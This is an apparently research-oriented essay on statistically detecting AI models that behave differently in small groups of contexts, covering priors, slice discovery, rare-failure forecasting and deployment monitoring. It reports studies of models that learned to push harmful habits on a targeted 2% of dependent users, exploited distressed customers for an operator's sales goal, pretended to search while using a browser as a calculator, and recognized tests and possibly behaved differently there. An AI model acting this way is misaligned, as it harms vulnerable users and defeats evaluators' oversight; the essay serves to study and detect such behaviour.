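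*DEPART* can't settle whether these remaining deviations are sparse. It models them as normally distributed, so a standard deviation of five points could come from many small deviations or a few large ones. It also measures benchmark accuracy, and rare failures such as insecure code may follow a different pattern. Plotting the deviations for every model-language pair would be a good first step.

### Checks that reveal a shifted group

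In a posterior predictive check, the evaluator simulates new results from the fitted statistical model and compares them with the real ones. *Bayesian Estimation of Generalized Log-Linear Poisson Item Response Models for Fluency Scores* recommends reducing the comparison to a single number when there are too many test items to inspect by eye. The check can then detect only the kinds of misfit that affect that number.

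For the example with 50 languages, the number of flags would be a bad choice because it would show no sign of a problem. With q at 0.02 and the usual slab, the model predicts about 4.5 flags among 400 contexts, and the evaluator will see about five.

The number of contexts with three to six failures is more revealing. The model predicts about 33, but the real test would produce about 61, which is five standard deviations higher. An evaluator can run this check without suspecting any particular group, but it doesn't identify which group is behaving differently.

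The total number of failures in the 50 languages shows the mismatch most clearly. The model predicts 59, give or take 14, but the real total would be around 200. The simulation should draw new labels and failure rates from the prior for each context. If it reuses the rates already fitted to the data, the predicted total rises to about 118, because those rates have partly shifted toward the observed failures.

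Comparing residuals by group is even simpler. A residual here is the number of failures in a context minus the number expected at the core rate. Wallin and Huang describe a method for school tests that fits one model to everybody, then compares the groups' average residuals and average squared residuals. In the low-resource languages, the average residual would be three failures per context, about 21 standard errors above zero.

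The spread of the residuals helps distinguish a shifted group from a group with many deviators. If all 50 languages fail 8% of the time, their failure counts have a variance of about 3.7. If 33 of them failed 2% of the time and 17 failed 20%, the average would be almost the same, but the variance would be about 21. The shifted group needs its own core rate, while the group with many deviators needs its own deviation share.

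A large shifted group can also distort the core rate that defines the residuals. The evaluator can remove the suspicious group, re-estimate the core rate and repeat the comparison, but Wallin and Huang warn that this kind of procedure can settle on a wrong answer.

These comparisons need a list of groups. Evaluators should at least check language, type of user, tools, length of task and who wrote the prompts. They can also use what Wallin and Huang call recursive partitioning, which searches the recorded features for splits that separate contexts with different failure rates. The search will find some differences by chance, so evaluators should confirm any split with new runs. If nobody recorded the feature that defines a group, the excess of contexts with three to six failures may be the only sign that the group exists.

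## How the division into contexts decides what can be found

CrowdStrike could see the Tibet effect in DeepSeek-R1 because it compared results by trigger word. If it had grouped the same runs by coding task instead, each of the 50 tasks would have contained every trigger word in equal numbers. A shift in the Tibetan configuration alone would then have barely changed the rate of vulnerable code in any task, and no prior could have recovered the effect from those 50 rates. An analysis with a spike-and-slab prior compares only the contexts the evaluator defines, so a difference between users within one context matters only as far as it changes that context's rate.

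### Dilution

Imagine that one of the 400 contexts consists of requests for personal advice. For 98% of the users who make them, the model fails 2% of the time, as it does in the core. The other 2% are unusually dependent on the model, and with them it fails 80% of the time. If the evaluator draws a random user for each run, the context's failure rate is

0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 80% = 3.6%.

On average, only one of this context's 50 runs involves a dependent user. The context has about a 0.2% chance of reaching the seven failures needed for a flag, and would have only a 3% chance if the threshold were five.

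If those users had their own context, five runs would usually be enough. Three failures in five runs give a deviation probability of 0.95, and the model would fail at least three times in 94% of such tests.

If a share f of a context's users have failure rate r, the context's rate is p0 + f(r − p0), so its excess over the core is proportional to f. The table keeps r at 80%. Its last column uses the earlier rule of thumb for when a context begins to stand out from the unluckiest core contexts.

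| Affected share of the context | Context's failure rate | Chance of a flag with 50 runs | Runs needed to begin to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 20% | 17.6% | 80% | 25 |
| 10% | 9.8% | 21% | 74 |
| 5% | 5.9% | 3% | 234 |
| 2% | 3.6% | 0.2% | about 1,190 |

Each time the affected share halves, the number of runs needed roughly triples. The 1,190 runs in the last row would include about 24 with dependent users, nearly five times as many as would be needed if those users had a separate context.

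Differences within a context can also cancel out. If a model writes vulnerable code 28% of the time for half of a context's users and 10% of the time for the other half, the context's rate is 19%, the same as the ordinary rate in CrowdStrike's test. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) shows the same problem in audits of how confident language models are. Opposite errors in two subgroups can cancel at every confidence level, and an audit based only on confidence scores will not detect them.

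### A model that learned to target 2% of its users

The 2% figure comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling or drinking. A language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of the conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. Training then made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and the cycle repeated.

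Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habits. The rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot saw background notes on each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

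Williams and colleagues then gave the trained models two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no differences from the original model. The tests consist of quiz questions, pieces of work to comment on and unfinished sentences. They contain no notes about a dependent user, so they leave out the affected context altogether, which is worse than diluting it. A test with users drawn at random from the training population would have included a few such users and given the results in the last row of the table.

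An evaluator who suspected this kind of targeting might create separate contexts for gullible and independent users. That would have worked in the main experiment, but not in a variant where the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another variant, both kinds of user began with identical notes and messages, so no division by opening prompt could have separated them. The model could tell them apart only as the conversation went on, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

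Half of the users in these variants were gameable, and all of them were simulated. Evidence from real conversations suggests that the affected share could be well below 2%. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude in *Who's in Charge?* and found signs of severe user vulnerability in about one in 300. If a model failed 80% of the time with those users and 2% of the time with everyone else, its overall failure rate would be 2.26%. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Williams and colleagues had assumed this kind of feedback.

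Later work suggests that it is hard to predict which models will target some of their users. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three of the same settings and measured the gap in harmful behaviour between gameable and other users. Larger models had a smaller gap in the therapy setting (rank correlation between size and gap of −0.84) but a larger one when users asked a general chatbot for advice (0.81). Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict the gap. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model's size or benchmark scores to decide whether to test vulnerable users separately.

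A model's behavior can shift in every context at once, leaving no deviating context to find. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated users, some of whom were validation-seekers who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had already decided whether the writer was at fault. When the model couldn't see what each user wanted during training, it became more willing to side with everybody. For every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, it sided with writers who were at fault three to four percentage points more often. The increase was almost as large for writers who asked for an honest answer (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points). When the training stated each user's goal, the increase was mostly confined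 to validation-seekers. A spike-and-slab prior could flag that narrower change if those users had their own context. When the model sides more with everybody, the core rate itself rises, and only a comparison with the original model would reveal the change.

### Customers who disclose a weakness

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for targeting in 15 existing models that had been given no special training. The models played customer-service assistants whose operator had given them a sales goal hidden from the customer. The study covered 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether to accept an airline voucher or a refund.

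1. The researchers asked each model 20 times which option it would recommend, and kept the decision only if at least 80% of the clear answers agreed.
2. They made the other option the operator's goal, so that any push toward it went against the model's own advice.
3. They wrote customer messages in pairs that differed by one sentence. One customer said that money was extremely tight and the other that it was not an issue. Three more pairs covered distress, lack of knowledge and having nobody to talk to.
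4. Two language models labelled the 619,600 replies for whether they pushed the goal and whether they used the customer's situation as a reason to accept it.

The targeting effect is the increase in such exploitation that the goal causes for the vulnerable customer, minus the increase it causes for the matched customer. The two messages are otherwise the same, so the difficulty of the decision cancels out.

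Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 used distress or money worries to do it. When the goal was stated openly, the nine open models showed a targeting effect of 10.4 percentage points for money worries (95% interval 8.3 to 12.4) and 6.7 points for distress (5.2 to 8.2). Having nobody to talk to made no clear difference, and customers who lacked knowledge were 3.4 points less exposed than their controls. If an evaluator had put all four kinds of vulnerable customer into one context, the average effect would have been about 3.4 points, a third of the effect for money worries.

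Even the separate figures average over some variation. When the goal was to sell a more expensive or faster option, distress raised exploitation by 14.5 points, more than twice its overall effect. One model, GPT-5.4-mini, reversed the pattern for customers who were short of money and was 6.7 points less likely to exploit them than those who weren't.

The labels for exploitation are less certain than those for pushing. The two language models agreed less often on exploitation, though when they agreed, their labels matched those of human annotators 96% of the time.

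### Finding contexts in the data

Jiang and colleagues chose the four situations in advance. An evaluator without such a list can search for contexts in the prompts or in the results. Machine-learning researchers use "slice" for a group of inputs on which a model does badly, and "slice finding" or "slice discovery" for the search for such groups. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that early methods relied on recorded categories, which help only if they include the one that matters.

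Clustering can divide prompts into contexts without recorded categories. A program turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups prompts with similar numbers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) used such clusters as contexts for comparing a model before and after a change. In each context, a language model proposed a difference between the two versions, and the researchers tested it on other prompts. In one case, a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, the choice of prompts decided whether the method found any side effects. It confirmed no differences in 135 contexts built from statements about personality and values, but about ten in 50 contexts built from unfinished texts about people and other entities.

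Clustering by meaning groups similar topics together, which is often the wrong division for finding vulnerable users. A dependent user and an independent one may ask for help with gambling in almost the same words. Pope and colleagues warn that their method looks at typical responses and may miss rare failures. Including the user's background in the clustered text might help, but the clusters could still mostly follow topic.

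Subgroup scans search for combinations of features with high failure rates. *Divisi* (2025) applied one to prompts that can draw unsafe responses from language models, using 5,000 clusters of related words as features. In one subgroup, defined by two of these clusters and containing prompts about evading the authorities, both of the responses compared were unsafe 84% of the time. In another analysis, the responses to a prompt differed in safety 15.9% of the time on average, 29% when the prompt asked for addresses, and more than 38% when it also matched a second rule. *CB-SLICE* (2026) points out that a broad slice of images, such as blond men, can contain several narrower groups that a classifier gets wrong for different reasons, so a slice that captures every error may be less useful than one whose errors share a single cause.

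People can also help find slices. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had a program choose errors for an annotator to label as inside or outside a slice. For several slices in a test of toxicity detection, the method reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the labels. This could greatly reduce how much an evaluator has to read after noticing a possible pattern in a few failures.

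A language model can propose the features. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They showed a language model 30 inputs from each data set, but none of the tested model's responses, and asked it what might influence the decisions. For each suggestion, they created pairs of inputs that differed only in that feature. The method found known effects of gender and ethnicity as well as new ones, including Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing. When the researchers planted secret biases in a model, the method detected 85% of them. It can't detect a bias based on a feature that the language model doesn't propose, and a language model would be unlikely to propose favourite colour as a feature.

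These methods require the evaluator to know what counts as a failure or a decision. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead search for words that are more common in one set of outputs than in another. They found, for example, that changing a doctor's surname in a prompt greatly changed how often the resulting stories were about men. In a test where 80% of the doctors in one set and 50% in the other were male, a simple word-counting method detected the difference with ten texts per set, while two data-mining methods needed 50. An evaluator could use this kind of search to decide what to score before looking for deviators.

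### Testing a context on the runs that suggested it

Searching for contexts can make some appear to deviate by chance. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of failing on each of 20,000 runs, and a program examines 10,000 candidate subgroups of 50 runs each. About five will contain six or more failures by chance. If the evaluator adds these five to the list of contexts and keeps the deviation share at 2%, each will have a deviation probability of at least 0.71, even though the model's underlying failure rate is the same everywhere.

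The formula for the deviation probability is still correct, but the evaluator has left the other 9,995 candidates out of the model. If the model included all 10,000 and estimated the deviation share from them, the odds against a first deviator would be 10,000 to 1, and six failures would give a deviation probability of about 1%. This correction requires a list of the candidates. If a person or a language model reads the failures and thinks of a context that fits them, nobody can know how many other contexts they would have thought of had the failures been different.

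Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how much a search can exaggerate a difference. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 questions about documents and compared its error rates for 34 features of the questions. In the half of the data used for the search, questions with many named entities had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the rest, but in the other half the difference was five points. In the same benchmark sample, where the overall error rate was 51%, an established slice-finding program reported groups with error rates of 85% to 93%. However, none of the features that Repantis and colleagues tested in that sample passed their checks.

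To solve this problem, the evaluator fixes the definition of each suspicious context, writes new prompts that fit it, and computes the deviation probability from the new runs alone. A false context from the search would typically have one failure in 50 new runs, which gives a deviation probability of 0.004. Testing all five contexts would take 250 runs, little more than 1% of the original budget. This is easier for AI evaluators than for most scientists, who can't get new patients or more years of economic data on demand.

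When retesting suspicious contexts, the evaluator can still combine the runs from both stages, as advised earlier, if the contexts were fixed before any results were seen, because the contexts that looked ordinary stay in the model. If the results helped to define a context, the runs that suggested it can't also count as evidence for it, so the evaluator needs a second set of runs to test it. Contexts based only on the prompts, like those suggested in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, don't need a second set.

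If new runs are impossible, for example because the data are old deployment logs, the evaluator can use one half of the data to find contexts and the other half to test them. All the responses to one prompt should go into the same half, as Pope and colleagues arranged. Otherwise, a prompt that always fails could lead the evaluator to a context in the first half and then seem to confirm it in the second. Splitting the data also makes real differences harder to detect. With 25 runs left for testing instead of 50, the chance of flagging a context that fails 20% of the time falls from 90% to 58%. In simulations with 55 examples for the search and 60 for the check, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 4% of the time. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) recovers some of the lost power with cross-fitting,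 in which each part of the data is used to test hypotheses formed from the rest. This is valid only if small changes in the data barely affect those hypotheses.

Splitting the data so that one part forms the groups and another tests them can fail completely if done carelessly. *Reducing double-dipping in single-cell topic models with three-way count splitting* (2026) examined a method from biology that groups genes by their activity and then tests individual genes. When the tests reused the data that had formed the groups, 36% of the genes with no real effect came out as significant, instead of the intended 5%. An ordinary two-way split gave 38%, because the grouping model still used the held-out measurement of the gene under test. A three-way split that prevented this reduced the figure to between 6% and 8%. An evaluator would make the same mistake by splitting the runs correctly but assigning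 the held-out runs to contexts with a program that uses their responses.

Shrinkage offers some protection when splitting the data is impractical. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) simulated methods that choose subgroups and estimate their effects from the same data. Methods that did not shrink the effects performed poorly because the subgroups with the luckiest results looked best. The Bayesian methods, which did shrink them, generally gave the narrowest intervals.

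### How finely to divide

Smaller contexts reduce dilution, but with a fixed budget each one gets fewer runs. The next table shows this tradeoff for a group of users who account for one in every 400 runs and with whom the model fails 20% of the time. The total of 20,000 runs and the prior stay the same throughout.

| Contexts | Runs in each | Where the group's runs are | Failures needed for a flag | Chance that the group causes a flag |
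|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | a quarter of one context | 15 | 32% |
| 200 | 100 | half of one context | 10 | 67% |
| 400 | 50 | exactly one context | 7 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 10 | spread over five contexts | 4 | 47% |
| 4,000 | 5 | spread over ten contexts | 3 | 45% |

The division that matches the group works best, but an evaluator looking for unknown deviators doesn't know how large the group is. In the last two rows, a flag would also identify only one of the group's five or ten contexts, so the evaluator might not realize that the contexts belong together.

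One way around this is to test contexts of several sizes at once. *EvalTree* (2025) divides a benchmark's questions into clusters, divides those into smaller clusters, and labels every branch with the capability it tests. An evaluator could compute a failure rate at each level of such a tree, but the same run would then belong to several contexts, which breaks the assumption that contexts are independent. Contexts can also overlap without a tree. If a model fails with teenagers who ask medical questions in Swahili, those failures count toward the contexts for teenagers, medicine and Swahili. The marginal likelihood multiplies the contexts' densities as if they came from different runs, so it treats one problem as up to three deviators and overstates how much information the data provide about q. In a test with deliberately difficult lookup tasks, Repantis and colleagues confirmed six patterns,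 but five of them were versions of the same pattern.

*SubROC* (2025) searches for subgroups where a classifier performs unusually well or badly. It then tests them on separate data with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that remains valid under any dependence between the tests. For 400 contexts, this version divides the original's p-value thresholds by about 6.6. The procedure produces a list of subgroups but doesn't give the probability that each one deviates.

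To keep the deviation probabilities, an evaluator can put the prior on features instead of contexts:

log odds of failure in a run = μ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … .

Each x is 1 if the run has a particular feature, such as a teenage user or a prompt in Swahili, and each β is zero with probability 1 − q. Every run is now counted once, however many features it has. As in other regressions with this prior, the evaluator needs a sampler, and the data can't separate two features that always occur together. If the model fails only when a teenager asks about medicine in Swahili, that combination also needs its own term. With 30 features there are 4,060 combinations of three, so the evaluator again has to decide which to include.

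## Contexts that were never tested

However an evaluator divides the test, some contexts will have no runs. For these, the analysis returns the prior. Without runs, there is no evidence about whether a context is core or a deviator, so the odds that it deviates stay at q/(1 − q). In the running example, its deviation probability is 2%, and its expected failure rate is 2.36%, the same as the average over the tested contexts. There is a 0.8% chance that the model's failure rate there exceeds 20%.

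Results from other contexts can change these figures only through the estimates that all contexts share, such as q. If eight of the 400 tested contexts clearly deviate, a uniform prior on q gives a 95% interval for q of about 1% to 4%. The evaluator should then expect roughly 100 to 400 of 10,000 untested contexts to deviate, but can't tell which.

Even this holds only if the untested contexts are exchangeable with the tested ones, and they often aren't. Evaluators leave contexts out because they are rare or hard to build, or because nobody thought of them, and the model's developers may have neglected them in training for the same reasons. Knowing something about an untested context helps predict its failure rate. For example, if the model fails 8% of the time in the low-resource languages that were tested, a prior with a separate core rate for that group predicts 8% for the next such language.

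### What a clean test rules out

If a behaviour never occurs in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The limit is the rate p at which the behaviour would have a 5% chance of never occurring in n runs, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because −log(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

A context with 50 clean runs could still have a failure rate of about 6%, three times the core rate. The upper limit for the whole test is much lower. If the model never threatens a user in the 20,000 runs, the limit on the rate of threats is 0.015%.

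But that limit applies only to the mixture of contexts in the test, where each context gets one of every 400 runs. If the model makes threats in just one context, its rate there could be as high as 6% without exceeding the limit. If that context accounts for 10% of real conversations, the model could threaten users in 0.6% of all conversations, which is 40 times the limit. The rule gives no limit for contexts outside the test.

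The rule of three also assumes that the evaluator would notice a single occurrence. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) were more cautious in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They ran an automated audit on about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004%. Their limit was nearly seven times higher, at about 0.003%, or 29 cases of each kind per million conversations, because they assumed that the audit would reliably detect a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

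### How much traffic falls in unseen contexts

An evaluator with a random sample of real conversations can estimate how many future ones will belong to contexts missing from the sample. The Good–Turing estimate is

share of traffic in unseen contexts ≈ contexts seen exactly once / conversations sampled.

Suppose the evaluator sorts 20,000 conversations into contexts, and 60 contexts appear exactly once. The estimated share of future conversations that fall in unseen contexts is then 60/20,000, or 0.3%, which is about 3,000 of the next million.

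Alan Turing devised the method while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, which Good later forgot. One way to see why it works is to remove a random conversation from the sample. Its context disappears from the sample only if that context occurred exactly once, which has a probability of 60/20,000. One more conversation should have about the same chance of coming from a new context.

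*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that holds for any distribution of contexts. With 95% probability, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(log(80)/N),

where N is here the number of conversations. For 20,000 conversations this is 3.6 percentage points, far more than the estimate itself. The usual error is much smaller. If another 30 contexts appear exactly twice, a common approximation gives a standard error of about 0.05 points.

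The formula doesn't work for the running example. The evaluator gave every context 50 runs, so no context appears exactly once and the estimate is zero regardless of what users do. The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the conversations, since narrower contexts are more likely to appear only once.

Good–Turing estimates how much traffic is in unseen contexts but not how the model behaves there. If 2% of that traffic came from contexts where the model behaves differently, as in the tested contexts, those contexts would account for about 60 conversations in a million. If the model behaved differently in every unseen context, the figure would be 3,000.

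### Forecasting the worst request

A model can pass every run of a test and still have some chance of failing on each request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to forecast failures that the test is too small to contain. Their method has three steps:

1. For each request, they measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a reply shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
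2. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
3. They fit a straight line to these points and extend it to smaller shares, such as one request in 100,000.

Suppose a test of 1,000 requests gives the first two rows of this table, and the other high scores lie on the line between them.

| Share of requests | Elicitation probability reached | Source |
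|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |

On this line, −log p shrinks by a quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The worst of 100,000 requests would then succeed about once in 50 attempts, compared with once in 1,000 for the worst request in the test.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

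Measuring the elicitation probabilities takes a lot of computation, so most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient way to measure the chance of any harmful reply. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it requires access to the model's weights.

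Their results also show that one passed test is weak evidence of how a model will behave. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was sent once, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when each was sent 10,000 times. Rewording a request could also greatly change the probability of a harmful reply, even when the new wording wasn't meant to trick the model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Phi-4's probability from about one in a million to 19%. A model can therefore respond very differently to an untested wording than to a tested one, even within the same context.

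#### When the test lacks a rare kind of request

The forecast assumes that the straight line continues beyond the test and that real requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change what they ask for.

Even if the distribution stays the same, a small test can miss a rare kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built such a case with a model that had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were highly effective attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line then described only the milder attacks. The forecast also failed on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. When they measured risk as the chance that a reply began with an offensive word,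 the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

The password example is close to a core with a few deviators. If a test contains only core contexts, their highest scores are little help in predicting how the model behaves in a deviator. If one in 1,000 contexts is a deviator, a test of 400 contexts has a 67% chance of containing none. In that case, a spike-and-slab analysis would do no better than the forecast, because it would have no deviators to estimate the slab from.

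Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error in the password task by a factor of about 60. They tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters and on new sets of the same kinds of tasks.

### Unrecorded behaviours and later changes

A context can also look ordinary because the evaluator scored the wrong behavior. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking", and OpenAI had not been tracking it. If a context caused a model to do this in 20% of runs, but the evaluator scored only insecure code, the context would look like part of the core.

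A score can also miss part of the behaviour it is meant to measure. Schwarzer and Niekum's score was based on only the first token (a word or part of one) of each reply. When they sampled 8,064 longer replies from one model, the model revealed the password in 388, and in 170 of those only after the first token.

The evaluator can reduce this risk by having people or a language model read a sample of responses without a fixed list of failures to look for. If they find a new kind of failure, the evaluator can score the saved responses for it and repeat the analysis without running the model again. Each behaviour needs its own core rate and deviation share, since a context may deviate in one behaviour but not another.

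A model's behaviour can change after testing as developers update the instructions that accompany every conversation, add tools and attract new users. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. They caution that updates to the instructions and other adjustments may explain some of this variation. An evaluation from March may therefore predict behaviour in June poorly, even if nobody has retrained the model.

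### Models that recognize a test

If a model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, all 400 contexts belong to one unrepresentative group, and the evaluator has no runs from the contexts that matter, those in real use. The evaluator can estimate the core failure rate during tests to within a fraction of a percentage point and still know nothing about the rate in real use. Adding contexts won't help if the model recognizes those as tests too.

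Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into the two groups. Depending on the model, the chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one was 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than that developer's older ones.

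Ordinary tests may be even easier to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of standard test. It mislabelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect differed between models. It also cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which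 adding or removing their remarks about being tested had at most small effects on their answers. A model that recognizes a test could also behave worse, if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Some developers and evaluators already give such results less weight. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in those tests to represent what it would do in a real situation. In September 2026, the news site Transformer reported a similar judgement by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, which said that the low rates of misbehaviour of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

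Counting a model's remarks about being tested may miss tests that it recognizes without saying so. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model does not always say when it recognizes a test.

### Evidence from outside the test

#### Real conversations

Monitoring a deployed model provides runs in contexts that nobody thought to test. Suppose a new context appears in the logs and the model fails in five of the first 30 conversations there. With the core rate, slab and deviation share from the running example, the deviation probability rises from 0.02 to 0.84. With four failures it would be 0.38, and the evaluator could wait for more conversations or write new prompts of the same kind. The earlier test supplies the core rate and the slab, which 30 conversations could not. A drawback of monitoring is that users have already experienced the failures.

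Simulating a deployment can provide similar evidence before release. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified these simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

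Its forecasts of the rates themselves were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, when the real figure was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Such a simulation also misses very rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear among a million.

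Outside evaluators, who have no access to OpenAI's logs, could use WildChat instead. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

#### Targeted search

An evaluator can also search for prompts that make a model fail, but the number found is weak evidence of how common they are. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a search that keeps track of how probable such prompts are. It begins with random prompts from a fixed distribution, keeps those with the most severe results and generates similar prompts whose results are at least as severe. It then repeats this with a higher severity threshold.

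Suppose each round keeps the worst tenth. If 20 of 100 prompts show the target behaviour after three rounds, its estimated probability is

0.1³ × 20/100 = 0.0002,

or one in 5,000. In tests on 12 models, with excessively long or repetitive replies as the target, as few as 200 replies were enough for an estimate. The prompts came from an artificial distribution built with another language model, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not show how often real users would see the behaviour.

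An evaluator should not treat contexts found through a search as random draws when estimating the deviation share, q. Adding 20 failing contexts from a search to the original 400 would raise the estimate of q from 2% to almost 7%, although the model hasn't changed. The evaluator can instead use these contexts to learn about the slab, but a search favours severe deviators.

#### Model internals

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to suppress its recognition of a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This may not work as well on models that learned to recognize tests by themselves, and altering a model's internals could also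 cause failures unrelated to test recognition.

A spike-and-slab prior could help analyze such an experiment. The evaluator would run every context twice, once normally and once with recognition suppressed, and model the change in context i as

change in log odds of failure = Δ + ε_i.

Here Δ is the change shared by most contexts, and ε_i is zero except in the few that react differently. With 20,000 runs in each condition, an increase in the core failure rate from 2% to 3% would be more than six standard errors. A clearly nonzero Δ would mean the original test was unrepresentative as a whole, provided that a similar but unrelated adjustment did not cause the same shift. If Δ stayed near zero but a few ε_i were large, the evaluator would know in which contexts the model behaves differently when it doesn't recognize the test.

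The same model could compare test prompts with realistic versions of the same requests, or one month's logs with the next. In the monthly comparison, Δ would capture a change that affects every context, such as new instructions from the developer, and the deviators would be the contexts where something else had changed.
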